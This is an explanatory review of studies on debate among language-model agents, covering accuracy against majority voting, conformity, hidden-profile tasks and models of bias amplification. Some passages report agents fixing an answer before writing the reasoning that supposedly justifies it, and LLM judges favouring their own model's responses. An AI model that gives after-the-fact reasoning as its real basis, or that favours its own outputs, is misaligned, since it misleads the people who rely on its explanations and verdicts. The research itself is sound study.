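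If the agent with counts of 3 and 2 reads one peer answer, and its critique adds one more unit that goes to the right answer with probability 0.8, the agent's expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to (3 + 0.6 + 0.8)/7, or 0.629. A critique that was right only 60% of the time would leave the belief at 0.6, and a less accurate one would lower it. The critique therefore raises the expected belief only if its probability of favouring the right answer is higher than the agent's existing belief in that answer.

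Each round of debate helps less than the one before, because what it adds is a smaller share of the total. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar material, so their errors become more correlated and the effective number of voters falls. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debate often improves accuracy at first and then reduces it.

In this training method, the model first writes eight solutions to a maths problem that a program can mark. In the more successful version, the software then picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, shows both to the model in random order, and has it write new solutions. Training rewards correct final answers at both stages. The comparison model received the same kind of training without the second stage.

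Five agents then debated for one round on four sets of maths problems. With the comparison version of Qwen3-8B-Base, debate lowered average accuracy from the vote's 54.2% to 53.6%. After debate training, debate raised it by 4.9 points, from the vote's 56.7% to 61.6%. The gain from debate was also larger after debate training for the two smaller models, rising from 0.1 to 3.5 points for one and from 0.8 to 1.7 for the other.

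This is good evidence that an agent's ability to judge arguments can change the result. It is weaker evidence that debate is the best use of computing power, since the debate used ten answers and the vote used five. In a separate test without debate, votes by the same trained 8B model averaged 65.0% across the four benchmarks. Those votes used 32 answers per question on three benchmarks and four on the other, so voting and debate had different budgets in this comparison too.

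### A correct answer has to appear and then has to win

Agents can't choose a correct answer that nobody has proposed. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes how often agents propose correct answers from how well they recognize them. It defines "recoverable headroom" as the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the majority vote is wrong.

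Debate can correct many of a vote's mistakes and still score lower, because it can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues prove that the difference between the two scores always equals the number of right answers debate recovers that some agent had but the vote missed, plus the number it finds that no agent had proposed, minus the number the vote had right and debate gets wrong. Suppose a vote gets 70 out of 100 questions right. On 15 of the others, at least one agent has the right answer, and on the remaining 15 no agent does. If debate recovers six of the answers the vote missed, finds one that no agent had proposed, and gets four wrong that the vote had right, it gains three questions overall.

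An answer with fewer votes can win a debate only if the evidence for it outweighs the gap in votes. If three agents propose B and one proposes the correct answer A, the evidence for A must outweigh B's two extra votes, assuming the model had no earlier preference between A and B.

Zhao and colleagues took saved debates that contained both right and wrong proposals and changed only what one agent read. A correct response from a peer moved that agent's answer probabilities about as much as two short supporting messages did on hard science questions, and more than three such messages did on questions covering many subjects. They also removed every stated answer from pairs of correct and incorrect arguments and matched the arguments' lengths. The correct argument still left the agent more favourable to the right answer than the incorrect one did, with both models and both sets of questions. This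 is their best evidence that the agents respond to reasoning as well as to the number of supporters.

In another test, three messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. This shows how easily messages can change an agent's choice, but messages supporting a wrong answer might be just as effective.

They also tried to produce more correct answers. They made many variants of a model by adding small random changes to its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and selected four that seemed likely to be right on different questions. One selection method used known answers, and another used only the agreement among variants. The results below are for Qwen3-4B on eight sets of questions, with a budget of about 20 answers per question.

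| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote, original model | 71.6% |
| Debate, original model | 74.8% |
| Debate, variants selected without known answers | 76.2% |
| Vote, variants selected with known answers | 75.5% |
| Debate, variants selected with known answers | 77.0% |

A vote among the variants already produced most of the improvement over the original vote, so using different agents mattered at least as much as discussion. With the original model, debate's lead over the vote depends mainly on 60 questions labelled "Moral", on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without those questions, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

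Discussion itself improved accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' final selection step averaged 76.5% accuracy when applied directly to the initial answers and 78.5% when applied after three rounds of discussion. But discussion also eliminated some correct minority answers. In one group, the vote was initially right on 72.3% of questions, while at least one agent was right on 84.0%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%, so no agent still had a correct answer that the vote missed. Zhao and colleagues caution that their results do not show that debate is generally better than voting.

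### Does debate underperform, or do people run it badly?

The most direct defence of debate is that the agents' instructions are at fault. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that the usual formats reward the wrong behaviour. In competitive debate, two agents take opposite sides and try to convince a judge, so each benefits from a misleading argument if it works. Game theorists call messages cheap talk when sending them doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff. In one possible outcome, the messages carry no information about the truth and a sensible judge ignores them. Competition alone therefore can't guarantee an improvement, although it may still produce one. In consensus-seeking debate, agents try to agree, so a correct agent may drop an objection that the judge needed to hear.

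Chen and colleagues propose a collaborative format. Each agent looks for evidence that the other has missed, accepts the other's correct points, supports its claims with exact quotations that software checks, and states how its claims might be wrong. A judge then reads the whole exchange.

They tested it mainly on finding mistakes in other models' responses, using pairs of different models. This task suits debate because different models miss different mistakes. Always picking the correct member of a pair would reduce errors by 18% to 77% compared with the better model alone. The main measure was F2, a score out of 100 that combines the share of mistakes found with the share of reported mistakes that are real, and gives more weight to the share found.

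Over ten runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone. Paired with Llama-3.1-70B, a model of similar ability at this task, it scored 83.5 in the collaborative format, 82.1 in the consensus-seeking format and 62.1 in the competitive format. The instructions clearly matter, since the competitive format scored about 20 points lower than the other two. But collaboration beat ordinary consensus-seeking by only 1.4 points. When GPT-4o-mini collaborated with a much weaker partner, the score was 79.4, lower than GPT-4o-mini's score alone.

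Chen and colleagues also gave voting more computing power. A vote that sampled both models repeatedly levelled off at about 82 within 28 calls, and the collaborative format still did better, so its advantage did not come only from using more computing power. But this result concerns a particular debate format, with two different models and a task in which one model can point out what the other missed. *Debate or Vote* mostly tested identical agents with simpler instructions on ordinary exam questions, so both sets of results can be right.

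### Budgets and difficulty

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what debate is compared with. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested small models in debates with three agents and three rounds. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks. It had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers, and it scored 2.3 points lower than the vote on common-sense questions. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange.

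*Remember and Reweight* (2026) used the same budget of nine answers, but its version of debate had higher average accuracy than the vote on all three models tested. Its agents could draw on a memory of earlier experience, and its software gave more weight to confident agents. Plain debate can therefore lose its advantage when budgets are equal, but improved versions may still beat a vote.

Even when a debate and a vote each use nine answers, the comparison is not quite equal, because debating agents must also process one another's text. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports results for a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons at length before answering. On one benchmark, a single agent scored 85.0% using 1,473 tokens per question, while a debate among ten agents scored 90.0% using 21,472. Whether a gain of five percentage points justifies nearly 15 times as many tokens depends on how serious a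 mistake would be and how well a vote would have scored with the same number of tokens.

Difficulty also matters, but harder questions do not always favour debate. When Chen and colleagues compared methods on GSM8K with 16 model calls each, repeated sampling from the better model scored 90.8% and collaborative debate 90.6%. Accuracy was already so high that debate had little room to help. On a much harder set of 30 competition problems, debate scored 20.0% and sampling 13.3%, a difference of only two problems. With four or eight calls per problem, debate scored lower than sampling.

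Yoa and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,324 of the hardest problems in a maths collection. With GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary debate scored 86.4% and a vote among seven answers scored 84.7%, but debate used about two and a half times as many tokens. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, voting scored slightly higher than debate on the same problems, 56.7% to 56.0%.

Debate's advantage over a simple vote depends more on how many errors it could correct than on how hard the questions are. Debate can't improve on a vote when every agent is already right, and it has little chance of doing so when every agent is wrong. Mixed teams may gain more from debate on the questions in between. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents.

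Debate beat voting only slightly on average in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, with many gains and losses cancelling out. The paper also tested whether three independent answers to a question could show in advance if a debate was worth starting. Those answers could identify questions on which debate was safe, but not those on which it would help.

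## How do debating models end up sharing a wrong answer?

In the simplest case, a wrong answer spreads when an agent with the right answer reads its peers' answers and abandons its own. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, groups of three agents voted, debated for two rounds and voted again. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or the weaker Mistral-7B, in ten combinations. They answered grade-school maths problems, exam questions on many subjects, and everyday questions such as what reputation a product gets if it doesn't last. The second vote was less accurate than the first in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on the everyday questions. Many of the differences are no larger than about two points, the usual standard error, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single comparison. Agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right.

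The table gives the accuracy of the vote before and after debate for four of the groups.

| Group | Everyday questions | Exam questions | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Two Llama, one GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two Mistral, one GPT-4o-mini | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |

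Replacing one of three Llama agents with a Mistral agent increased the average loss from about 4 points to about 8 after debate, even though the two remaining Llama agents could have outvoted the Mistral agent. Replacing one with GPT-4o-mini instead turned the loss into a gain on two of the three benchmarks. Mixing models of different strength is therefore not harmful in itself, but the stronger agents don't reliably improve the weaker ones' answers.

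Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and they were more likely to do so in the second round than in the first. Social pressure could explain this, but so could uncertainty, since an agent is more likely to be alone with a right answer on a hard question, where it may have been less sure to begin with.

The experimenters also tried offering agents points for correct answers. Political scientists have found that paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias in what they say about facts, so the new prompt told each agent that a correct answer earned one point and that its goal was to earn as many as possible. Changes from right to wrong answers did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased. A reward can make someone more willing to state a truth they already know, but it doesn't help an agent that can't tell which answer is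 true. The points also existed only as a sentence in the prompt.

This experiment had no control in which agents reconsidered their answers without seeing their peers' answers, and its ordinary debate prompt asked each agent for an "updated answer". Some of the changes from right to wrong answers might therefore have happened without any peers.

### Reconsidering, conforming and being persuaded

Hao and colleagues can separate these causes because they put each copy of GPT-4o through all three conditions, starting from the same first answer. The table groups the copies by the least information that changed their answer. The second and third rows include only changes to an answer a peer had given.

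| What was enough to change the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' choices | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasons as well | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In another 1,687 cases the answer never changed, and 143 cases fitted none of these patterns. Reconsidering alone corrected 275 more answers than it spoiled. Conforming to peers' choices corrected 54 more than it spoiled, so it helped slightly overall. Where only the reasons made a difference, agents spoiled 20 more answers than they corrected, although a gap that small could be due to chance.

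Agents had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but few chances to use it. Hao and colleagues compared agents whose original answers had equal support from their peers. After seeing only their peers' choices, agents with a wrong answer adopted an available right one 33% of the time, while agents with a right answer switched to a wrong one 24% of the time. When agents also saw their peers' reasons, the figures were 40% and 32%. Among agents that had stuck to a wrong answer when reconsidering alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that had it.

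Agents are much more likely to finish with the right answer when more of their peers have it. Hao and colleagues used the answer key to construct the answers of four peers, and agents finished with the right answer 6% of the time when no peer had it, 14% when one did, 61% when two did and 89% when three did.

A convincing but mistaken explanation makes models more likely to end up sharing a wrong answer. In a further test, an agent that started with the right answer read a single peer's wrong answer. Hao and colleagues chose cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the figures are much higher than they would be in ordinary debates.

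| What the peer's message contained | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong answer | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| The wrong answer and general text that didn't solve the problem | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| The wrong answer and plausible reasoning about the question | 87% | 37% | 54% |

Plausible reasoning misled all three models more often than a bare answer did. General text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the wrong answer, so length alone can't explain the effect.

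### Answers that change before the reasoning begins

An agent that changes its answer usually writes an explanation for the change, but the explanation may come after the decision. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with three small open models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. In each debate, three copies of the same model argued for three rounds, and the study also ran a reflection control.

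Their benchmark has 2,400 questions, divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgment, and safety and refusal. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer, which may be a fact, an annotator's moral judgment or an expected behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. A "wrong" answer is therefore not always a factual error. For the other 700, which include moral trade-offs and public policy questions, the researchers recorded only whether agents changed position.

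To find out when an agent settled on a new answer, researchers interrupted it after it had read its peers' messages but before it had written anything. They added the words that introduce a final answer and checked which option the agent gave the highest probability. If that option matched the answer the agent gave after writing out its reasoning, they counted the answer as already fixed. The first two rows below give the share of changed answers that were fixed before the agent started writing.

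| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes already fixed, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Changes already fixed, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Accuracy, debate compared with first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Effective number of voters, debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
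| Effective number of voters, reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |

When agents changed their answers after reading their peers' responses, they had often settled on the new answer before writing any reasoning, so the reasoning explained a choice they had already made. Adding neutral filler text before the forced answer made little difference on Qwen, so the result doesn't depend on how much text comes in between. Adding Qwen's reasoning about a different question almost closed the gap between debate and reflection. That result is harder to interpret because the gap narrowed mostly through a rise in the reflection figure, to 48.0%.

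A model that changes its answer early may still have been persuaded, because it has processed all of its peers' arguments by the time it is interrupted. Batra and colleagues therefore tested the peers' answers and reasoning separately. On Qwen, showing only the final answers typically multiplied the odds of the peer's option against the agent's own by about 1.8, while showing the reasoning without the line that stated the final answer multiplied them by about 3.7. The reasoning may still have revealed the answer, so this test doesn't fully separate the effect of argument from conformity. However, Zhao and colleagues had removed such mentions in their own test and still found that correct arguments had an effect.

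Details unrelated to the argument also affected the agents' answers. When the researchers swapped the labels on two messages, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own earlier answer, the odds shifted toward that text by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, though its wording was unchanged. In a separate test, describing a peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record multiplied the odds of its answer by 1.7 to 6.7. Calling the peer a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public had a much smaller effect, and almost none on Llama. Giving weight to a good record is sensible if the record is real, but the agents had no way to check it.

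### More agreement, about the same accuracy

Debate changed the groups' accuracy much less than it changed how often they agreed. Qwen's majority was right on 88.0% of questions at the first vote and 89.2% after debate. Llama's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. These figures cover only multiple-choice questions on which every agent gave a readable answer. Counting unreadable first answers as mistakes would have made debate appear to raise accuracy by about three points.

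All three Qwen agents gave the same wrong answer on 6.6% of questions after reflection and 9.8% after debate. The majority answer was wrong on 10.8% of questions after debate, so about nine in ten of those errors were unanimous. For Llama, the share was about 86%. Reviewing only the questions on which the agents disagreed would therefore have missed most of the majority's errors.

A wrong consensus usually began as a wrong majority. When a group first split two to one and later became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. When the first majority was wrong, all the agents agreed on its answer after debate 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama. Even without communicating, they all ended on that wrong answer 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

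Batra and colleagues calculate the effective number of voters with the formula given earlier. For three agents, a value of 1.07 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, so their final answers together provide little more evidence than one agent's answer.

Copies of the same model tend to find the same questions easy or hard, and the three agents counted as only 1.27 to 1.62 effective voters after reflection, so debate did not reduce three independent voters to one. The difference between debate and reflection was larger on questions where the agents had disagreed at the start, with 1.15 to 1.33 effective voters after debate and 1.80 to 2.34 after reflection.

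A perfect discussion would also produce a low number. The engineers who pooled their independent evidence about the bridge would all give the same verdict, so they would count as one voter, but their verdict would rest on more evidence than any of them had alone. Debate should therefore be judged by how much it improves accuracy, and in these experiments the answer after debate was only slightly more accurate than the first vote.

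Most groups settled after the first exchange, with 90% of Qwen groups, 88% of Gemma groups and 70% of Llama groups making no further changes. In debates that ran to twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of groups that started out divided became unanimous, compared with about 36% after reflection. By the end of these debates, each group was equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters.

On Qwen, unanimity rose most on questions with no reference answer, by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy. Answers to these questions can't be marked wrong, but a reader who took the unanimity as three separate judgments would be misled in the same way.

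The three models are small, and each group contained copies of only one of them. These effects may differ in size for the strongest models or for groups that mix models.

### Right answers that disappear

Debate can also make it less likely that any agent has the right answer. *The Cost of Consensus* tested groups of ten identical agents over three rounds on hard exam questions and on maths problems with awkwardly large numbers. It included a reflection control and a second control in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. The second control checked whether a longer prompt alone was enough to cause harm.

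| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy of the final vote | Debate | Reflection | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Exam questions | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |

Agents did worse after reading peers' work on the same problem than after reading work on a different problem, so the length of the prompt can't explain the loss. The unrelated reasoning may have helped a little, because it contained competent arithmetic that the agents could imitate. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear difference between debate and reflection. A third model, Ministral-3-8B, scored 20.7% on maths after debate and 48.3% after reflection. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because the maths agents had to answer within a length limit that had made 82% of that model's replies unreadable when the researchers tried it on the exam questions.

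At the start, at least one of the ten Qwen agents had the right answer on 39.7% of the maths problems. After three rounds, this rose to 70.3% with reflection but only to 64.5% with debate. For Llama, it rose from 45.3% to 54.7% with reflection and to 48.7% with debate. The debating agents explored less and missed some right answers that reflection would have produced.

Other right answers were outvoted. On the exam questions, at least one Qwen agent had the right answer at the end of 74.3% of debates, while the vote was right in 60.7%. Part of that gap is luck, since at least one of ten agents choosing among four options will sometimes guess correctly.

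The agents' confidence would not have helped anyone find these minority answers. After debate, Qwen agents reported an average confidence of 95% on the exam questions, but only 60% of their answers were right. Agents with right answers were only 1.4 points more confident than agents with wrong ones. The gap was 4.2 points after reflection.

Excluding Ministral's maths results, agents in these debates gave their peers' most common previous answer between 58% and 86% of the time. These rates probably include agents that would have reached that answer anyway, so they overstate conformity. For Qwen on maths, the rate fell only from 73% to 69% when agents saw two peers instead of nine, which suggests that even a little contact is enough to make copies of one model converge on an answer.

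An agent with the right answer gave in to a wrong consensus in at most 18 of the 100 failed debates that Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) sorted by hand in *M3MAD-Bench*. Those 18 also include debates that deteriorated through repetition or formatting problems. In 65 others, the agents reinforced one another's false assumptions, which the researchers call "collective delusion". In the remaining 17, a right answer came up, but the final step that chose the group's answer missed it.

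Giving in therefore accounts for at most 18 of the 100 failures. This doesn't contradict the many right-to-wrong changes in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, which counted individual agents' changes in all debates, including those the group still got right. But the sample contains no successful debates and has no reflection control. Some of the 65 groups may have started with the same mistake, in which case the discussion failed to correct it rather than causing it.

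Copies of a model can start with the same mistake because they tend to do the same thing in the same situation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that began work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another experiment, the researchers asked each agent in a group to build something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another.

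Anthropic discusses these cases as conformity, but the agents with the matching names were alike from the beginning and had not changed their minds to fit in. Although the examples are anecdotes about choices rather than measured error rates, they help explain how a group of copies can have a wrong majority before the first message.

### Evidence that nobody mentions

In the experiments so far, every agent had the same facts. Members of a real committee often know different things, which gives them a much better reason to talk, but they may never mention the decisive facts.

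Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. The facts that every group member knows favour a wrong option. Each member also has private information, and the group can find the right option only by combining it. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses an evacuation as an example. Four agents must send people to West City, East Town or North Hill. They all know that West City is across a bridge and has hotels ready, and that East Town is through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers. North Hill, they know, has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. Each agent also has one more fact.

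| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water. |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel. |
| 4 | A huge fire is blocking the supply truck. |

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. But the first two private facts together mean the bridge is about to flood, and the last two mean the tunnel is probably impassable, which leaves only the road to North Hill. None of the four private facts seems important alone, so an agent may see no reason to mention its own.

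Shared facts also have more chances to come up. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact it knows. A fact that all four agents know will come up 76% of the time, but any one private fact will come up only 30% of the time. All four private facts will come up in fewer than 1% of discussions.

Human groups have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) describes a 2012 meta-analysis which found that they spend much more time on shared information than on private information, and find the right answer less often than groups in which everyone has all the facts. Li, Naito and Shirado compared people with GPT-4.1 on three tasks.

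| Share choosing correctly | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both, unlike in debates among copies with the same information. Nearly every GPT-4.1 agent started out wrong, so a vote without discussion would have been almost useless. But GPT-4.1 gained less than a third as much from discussion as it could have from having all the facts.

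Across 65 tasks and 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after group discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The researchers generated most of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and kept only those on which it did badly with partial information and well with full information. The low scores therefore apply only to situations in which the shared evidence is misleading.

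Li, Naito and Shirado had every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, to test whether agents failed to share the facts or failed to use them. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so most of the failure came from not sharing them. Larger groups did worse. Groups of three were right 51% of the time and groups of seven 2%, but the sizes were tested on different tasks, and most sizes had only a few tasks.

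In August 2026, Anthropic reported a similar test on its own, more recent models. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, in situations such as hiring someone or buying a property, and then voted. Each model took part in 400 decisions. Groups using Mythos 5, the most capable model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, because the shared facts favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time with every model.

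Anthropic concludes that groups perform better when the models in them are more intelligent. Li, Naito and Shirado found no reliable relationship of this kind among older models, and versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The large improvement with Mythos 5 suggests that some models can largely overcome the problem. But the other models in Anthropic's test were also close to perfect alone, so a high individual score is a poor guide to how well a group will do.

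Anthropic describes two ways groups fail. Agents either never volunteer their private facts, or mention them but don't press the point once a consensus has formed. Anthropic doesn't report how often each happened. Even Mythos 5 groups chose the wrong option about 15% of the time, on decisions that one agent with all the facts almost never got wrong.

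## How does a slight bias become a firm group position?

Copies of one model can also drift toward the same option when neither option is better and no copy has information the others lack. Suppose a model asked alone picks option A 52.5% of the time and option B 47.5%. If many copies read one another's choices and choose again, they may settle at 55% for A or at 94%, depending on how strongly the others' choices influence each copy. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains the difference with equations that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

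### An agent's own leaning and the pull of the others

Each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as -1, and m is the group's average. So m is 0 if the group is evenly split and 1 if every agent chooses A. The share of agents choosing A is (1 + m)/2.

Two things influence an agent's next choice. One is its own leaning, h, which is positive if it favours A. The other is the pull of the group, which is the strength of conformity, J, multiplied by the average from the previous round. An evenly divided group exerts no pull. The agent's choice is also partly random, and b is the inverse of that noise, so a larger b means less randomness. For a large group of identical agents, the average in the next round is

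m(t + 1) = tanh[b(J m(t) + h)].

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) turns any number into a value between -1 and 1. It barely changes numbers near zero but compresses large ones, so tanh(0.05) is about 0.05 and tanh(3) is about 0.995.

The table shows two groups, one with weak conformity and one with strong conformity. Both start evenly divided, with b = 1 and a leaning of h = 0.05.

| Round | J = 0.5 | J = 1.5 |
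|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Settled | 0.10 | 0.88 |

The groups are identical after one round, because neither had a majority to follow at the start. In the second round, the first group moves to tanh(0.5 × 0.05 + 0.05), or 0.07, and the second to tanh(1.5 × 0.05 + 0.05), or 0.12. The first group ends with 55% of its agents choosing A, and the second with 94%.

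The threshold between these two kinds of behaviour is bJ = 1. While m is small, tanh leaves its input almost unchanged, so each round roughly multiplies m by bJ and adds bh. If bJ is below 1, the increases shrink and the group settles near bh/(1 - bJ), which here is 0.05/0.5, or 0.10. If bJ is above 1, the increases grow until m is large enough for tanh to limit them.

Above the threshold, conformity produces most of the agreement, and the leaning mainly decides its direction. With J = 1.5 and no leaning, even a tiny accidental imbalance would carry the group to 0.86 or -0.86. A leaning of 0.05 raises the 0.86 only to 0.88. Near-unanimity is therefore poor evidence that the individual agents had a strong preference.

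The starting majority also affects where the strongly conforming group ends up. If that group begins at -0.5, with three-quarters of its agents choosing B, it settles at -0.83, against its own leaning. The weakly conforming group ends at 0.10 whichever side has the majority at the start. By the mirror-image test described earlier, strong conformity produces something like group polarization and weak conformity produces directional drift, although the agents lean the same way in both cases.

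### What happens at low temperature

Okawa treats sampling temperature, T, as the noise, so b = 1/T. This follows because the program divides the model's score for each option by T before converting the scores into probabilities. If two options' scores differ by 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at 0.2. For the group with J = 0.5, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 would raise bJ from 0.5 to 2.5, from well below the threshold to well above it.

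To test this, Okawa had small groups of agents choose between the symbols O and I, or decide whether Jane or John should get the first of two sets of tasks. Each agent saw only the others' choices. Okawa also added a preference of known strength by raising the model's score for one answer. Even a weak added preference led to near-unanimity at low temperatures, but usually not at high ones.

Two further tests used more realistic decisions. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each planned how to invest $10,000 and explained the plan in a sentence or two. They then spent seven rounds reading one another's plans and revising their own. In the other, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of responses, one from each model. At temperatures below about 0.5, the investment groups concentrated on US assets and the judges favoured their own model's responses, usually within one or two rounds.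 Performance was also worse at low temperatures.

The judging result is more convincing evidence of harm, because Okawa could compare the verdicts with human ratings. US companies make up about half the value of the world's stock markets, so a large US share isn't a mistake in itself. Okawa measured investment returns over only five weeks and acknowledges that short-term market movements could affect them.

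The contribution of conformity to the agreement is harder to determine, because a low temperature also makes each agent's own leaning more decisive. Even without conformity, agents with a leaning of h = 0.3 would average 0.29 at b = 1 and 0.91 at b = 5. Growth in the bias after the first round is better evidence of influence, but Okawa compares rounds with one another, not with a reflection control.

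Okawa also estimated J and h for each model from how groups' averages changed between rounds. DeepSeek-V3 had the strongest pull toward the majority. The basic version of Qwen and the Llama models had little gender leaning but conformed appreciably. For the GPT models, the estimated pull was negative, so agents tended to move away from the majority. Such a group can't amplify its leaning in this mathematical model, so the near-unanimity of GPT-4.1 Nano at low temperatures probably came more from the agents' own leaning than from conformity.

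### Why small groups change gradually

The equation describes a very large group, in which random choices almost cancel out, but they don't in a group of eleven. If every agent tossed a coin, the average size of m, ignoring its sign, would be 0.25 for eleven agents and 0.03 for 1,000. A small group can therefore look fairly united even when conformity is below the threshold.

Chance can also push a small group against its initial bias. If each agent picks A 52.5% of the time, the first vote will favour B in about 43% of groups of eleven, but in only about 5% of groups of 1,000. Strong conformity can then make that accidental majority last. Over many debates, these accidents make agreement rise smoothly as the temperature falls, instead of jumping at the threshold bJ = 1. Okawa found this gradual change in the experiments, and physicists see the same in small magnetic systems.

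Real debates usually have between three and ten agents, so the threshold is only a guide to when amplification becomes likely, and groups below it can still amplify a bias. Okawa also found that mixing different models made the change even more gradual.

### The study of 1,000 agents

In August 2026, news outlets reported that groups of 1,000 agents could reach agreement without being told to. The reports were based on *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which *Science Advances* published that month as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The lead author, Giordano De Marzo, is a different person from the DeMarzo of the persuasion-bias model.

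The agents chose between two meaningless labels, such as k and z. At each step, the software picked one agent, showed it the other agents' current choices under random names, and asked it to choose a label to support. The agent had no memory and couldn't see its own previous choice. The software also swapped the labels at random to cancel any bias toward a particular letter.

Nine of the ten models followed the equation above with h = 0. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. De Marzo and colleagues use the term "majority force" for the combined strength of conformity, which is equivalent to bJ.

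Full agreement requires a majority force well above 1, because a few agents will keep choosing the other option by chance. When nearly everyone agrees and the majority force is 2, each agent still dissents 1.8% of the time. A group of 50 would average about one dissenter and soon be unanimous by chance, while a group of 1,000 would average about 18 and almost never be unanimous. The force needed is about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

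For most models, the majority force also weakened in larger groups. The largest group that could readily agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. The evidence is weakest at that size because, in the preprint, the time to agreement for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents was measured in a single run, and the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is based on its measured majority force.

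De Marzo and colleagues' results disagree with Okawa's model on both group size and temperature. The model multiplies the pull by the number of peers an agent reads, so larger groups should conform more, but the pull usually weakened as groups grew. The model also sets b = 1/T, so conformity should depend on temperature, but the results showed no substantial difference between temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The shape of the equation fits both sets of experiments, but temperature may not control conformity as directly as the model implies.

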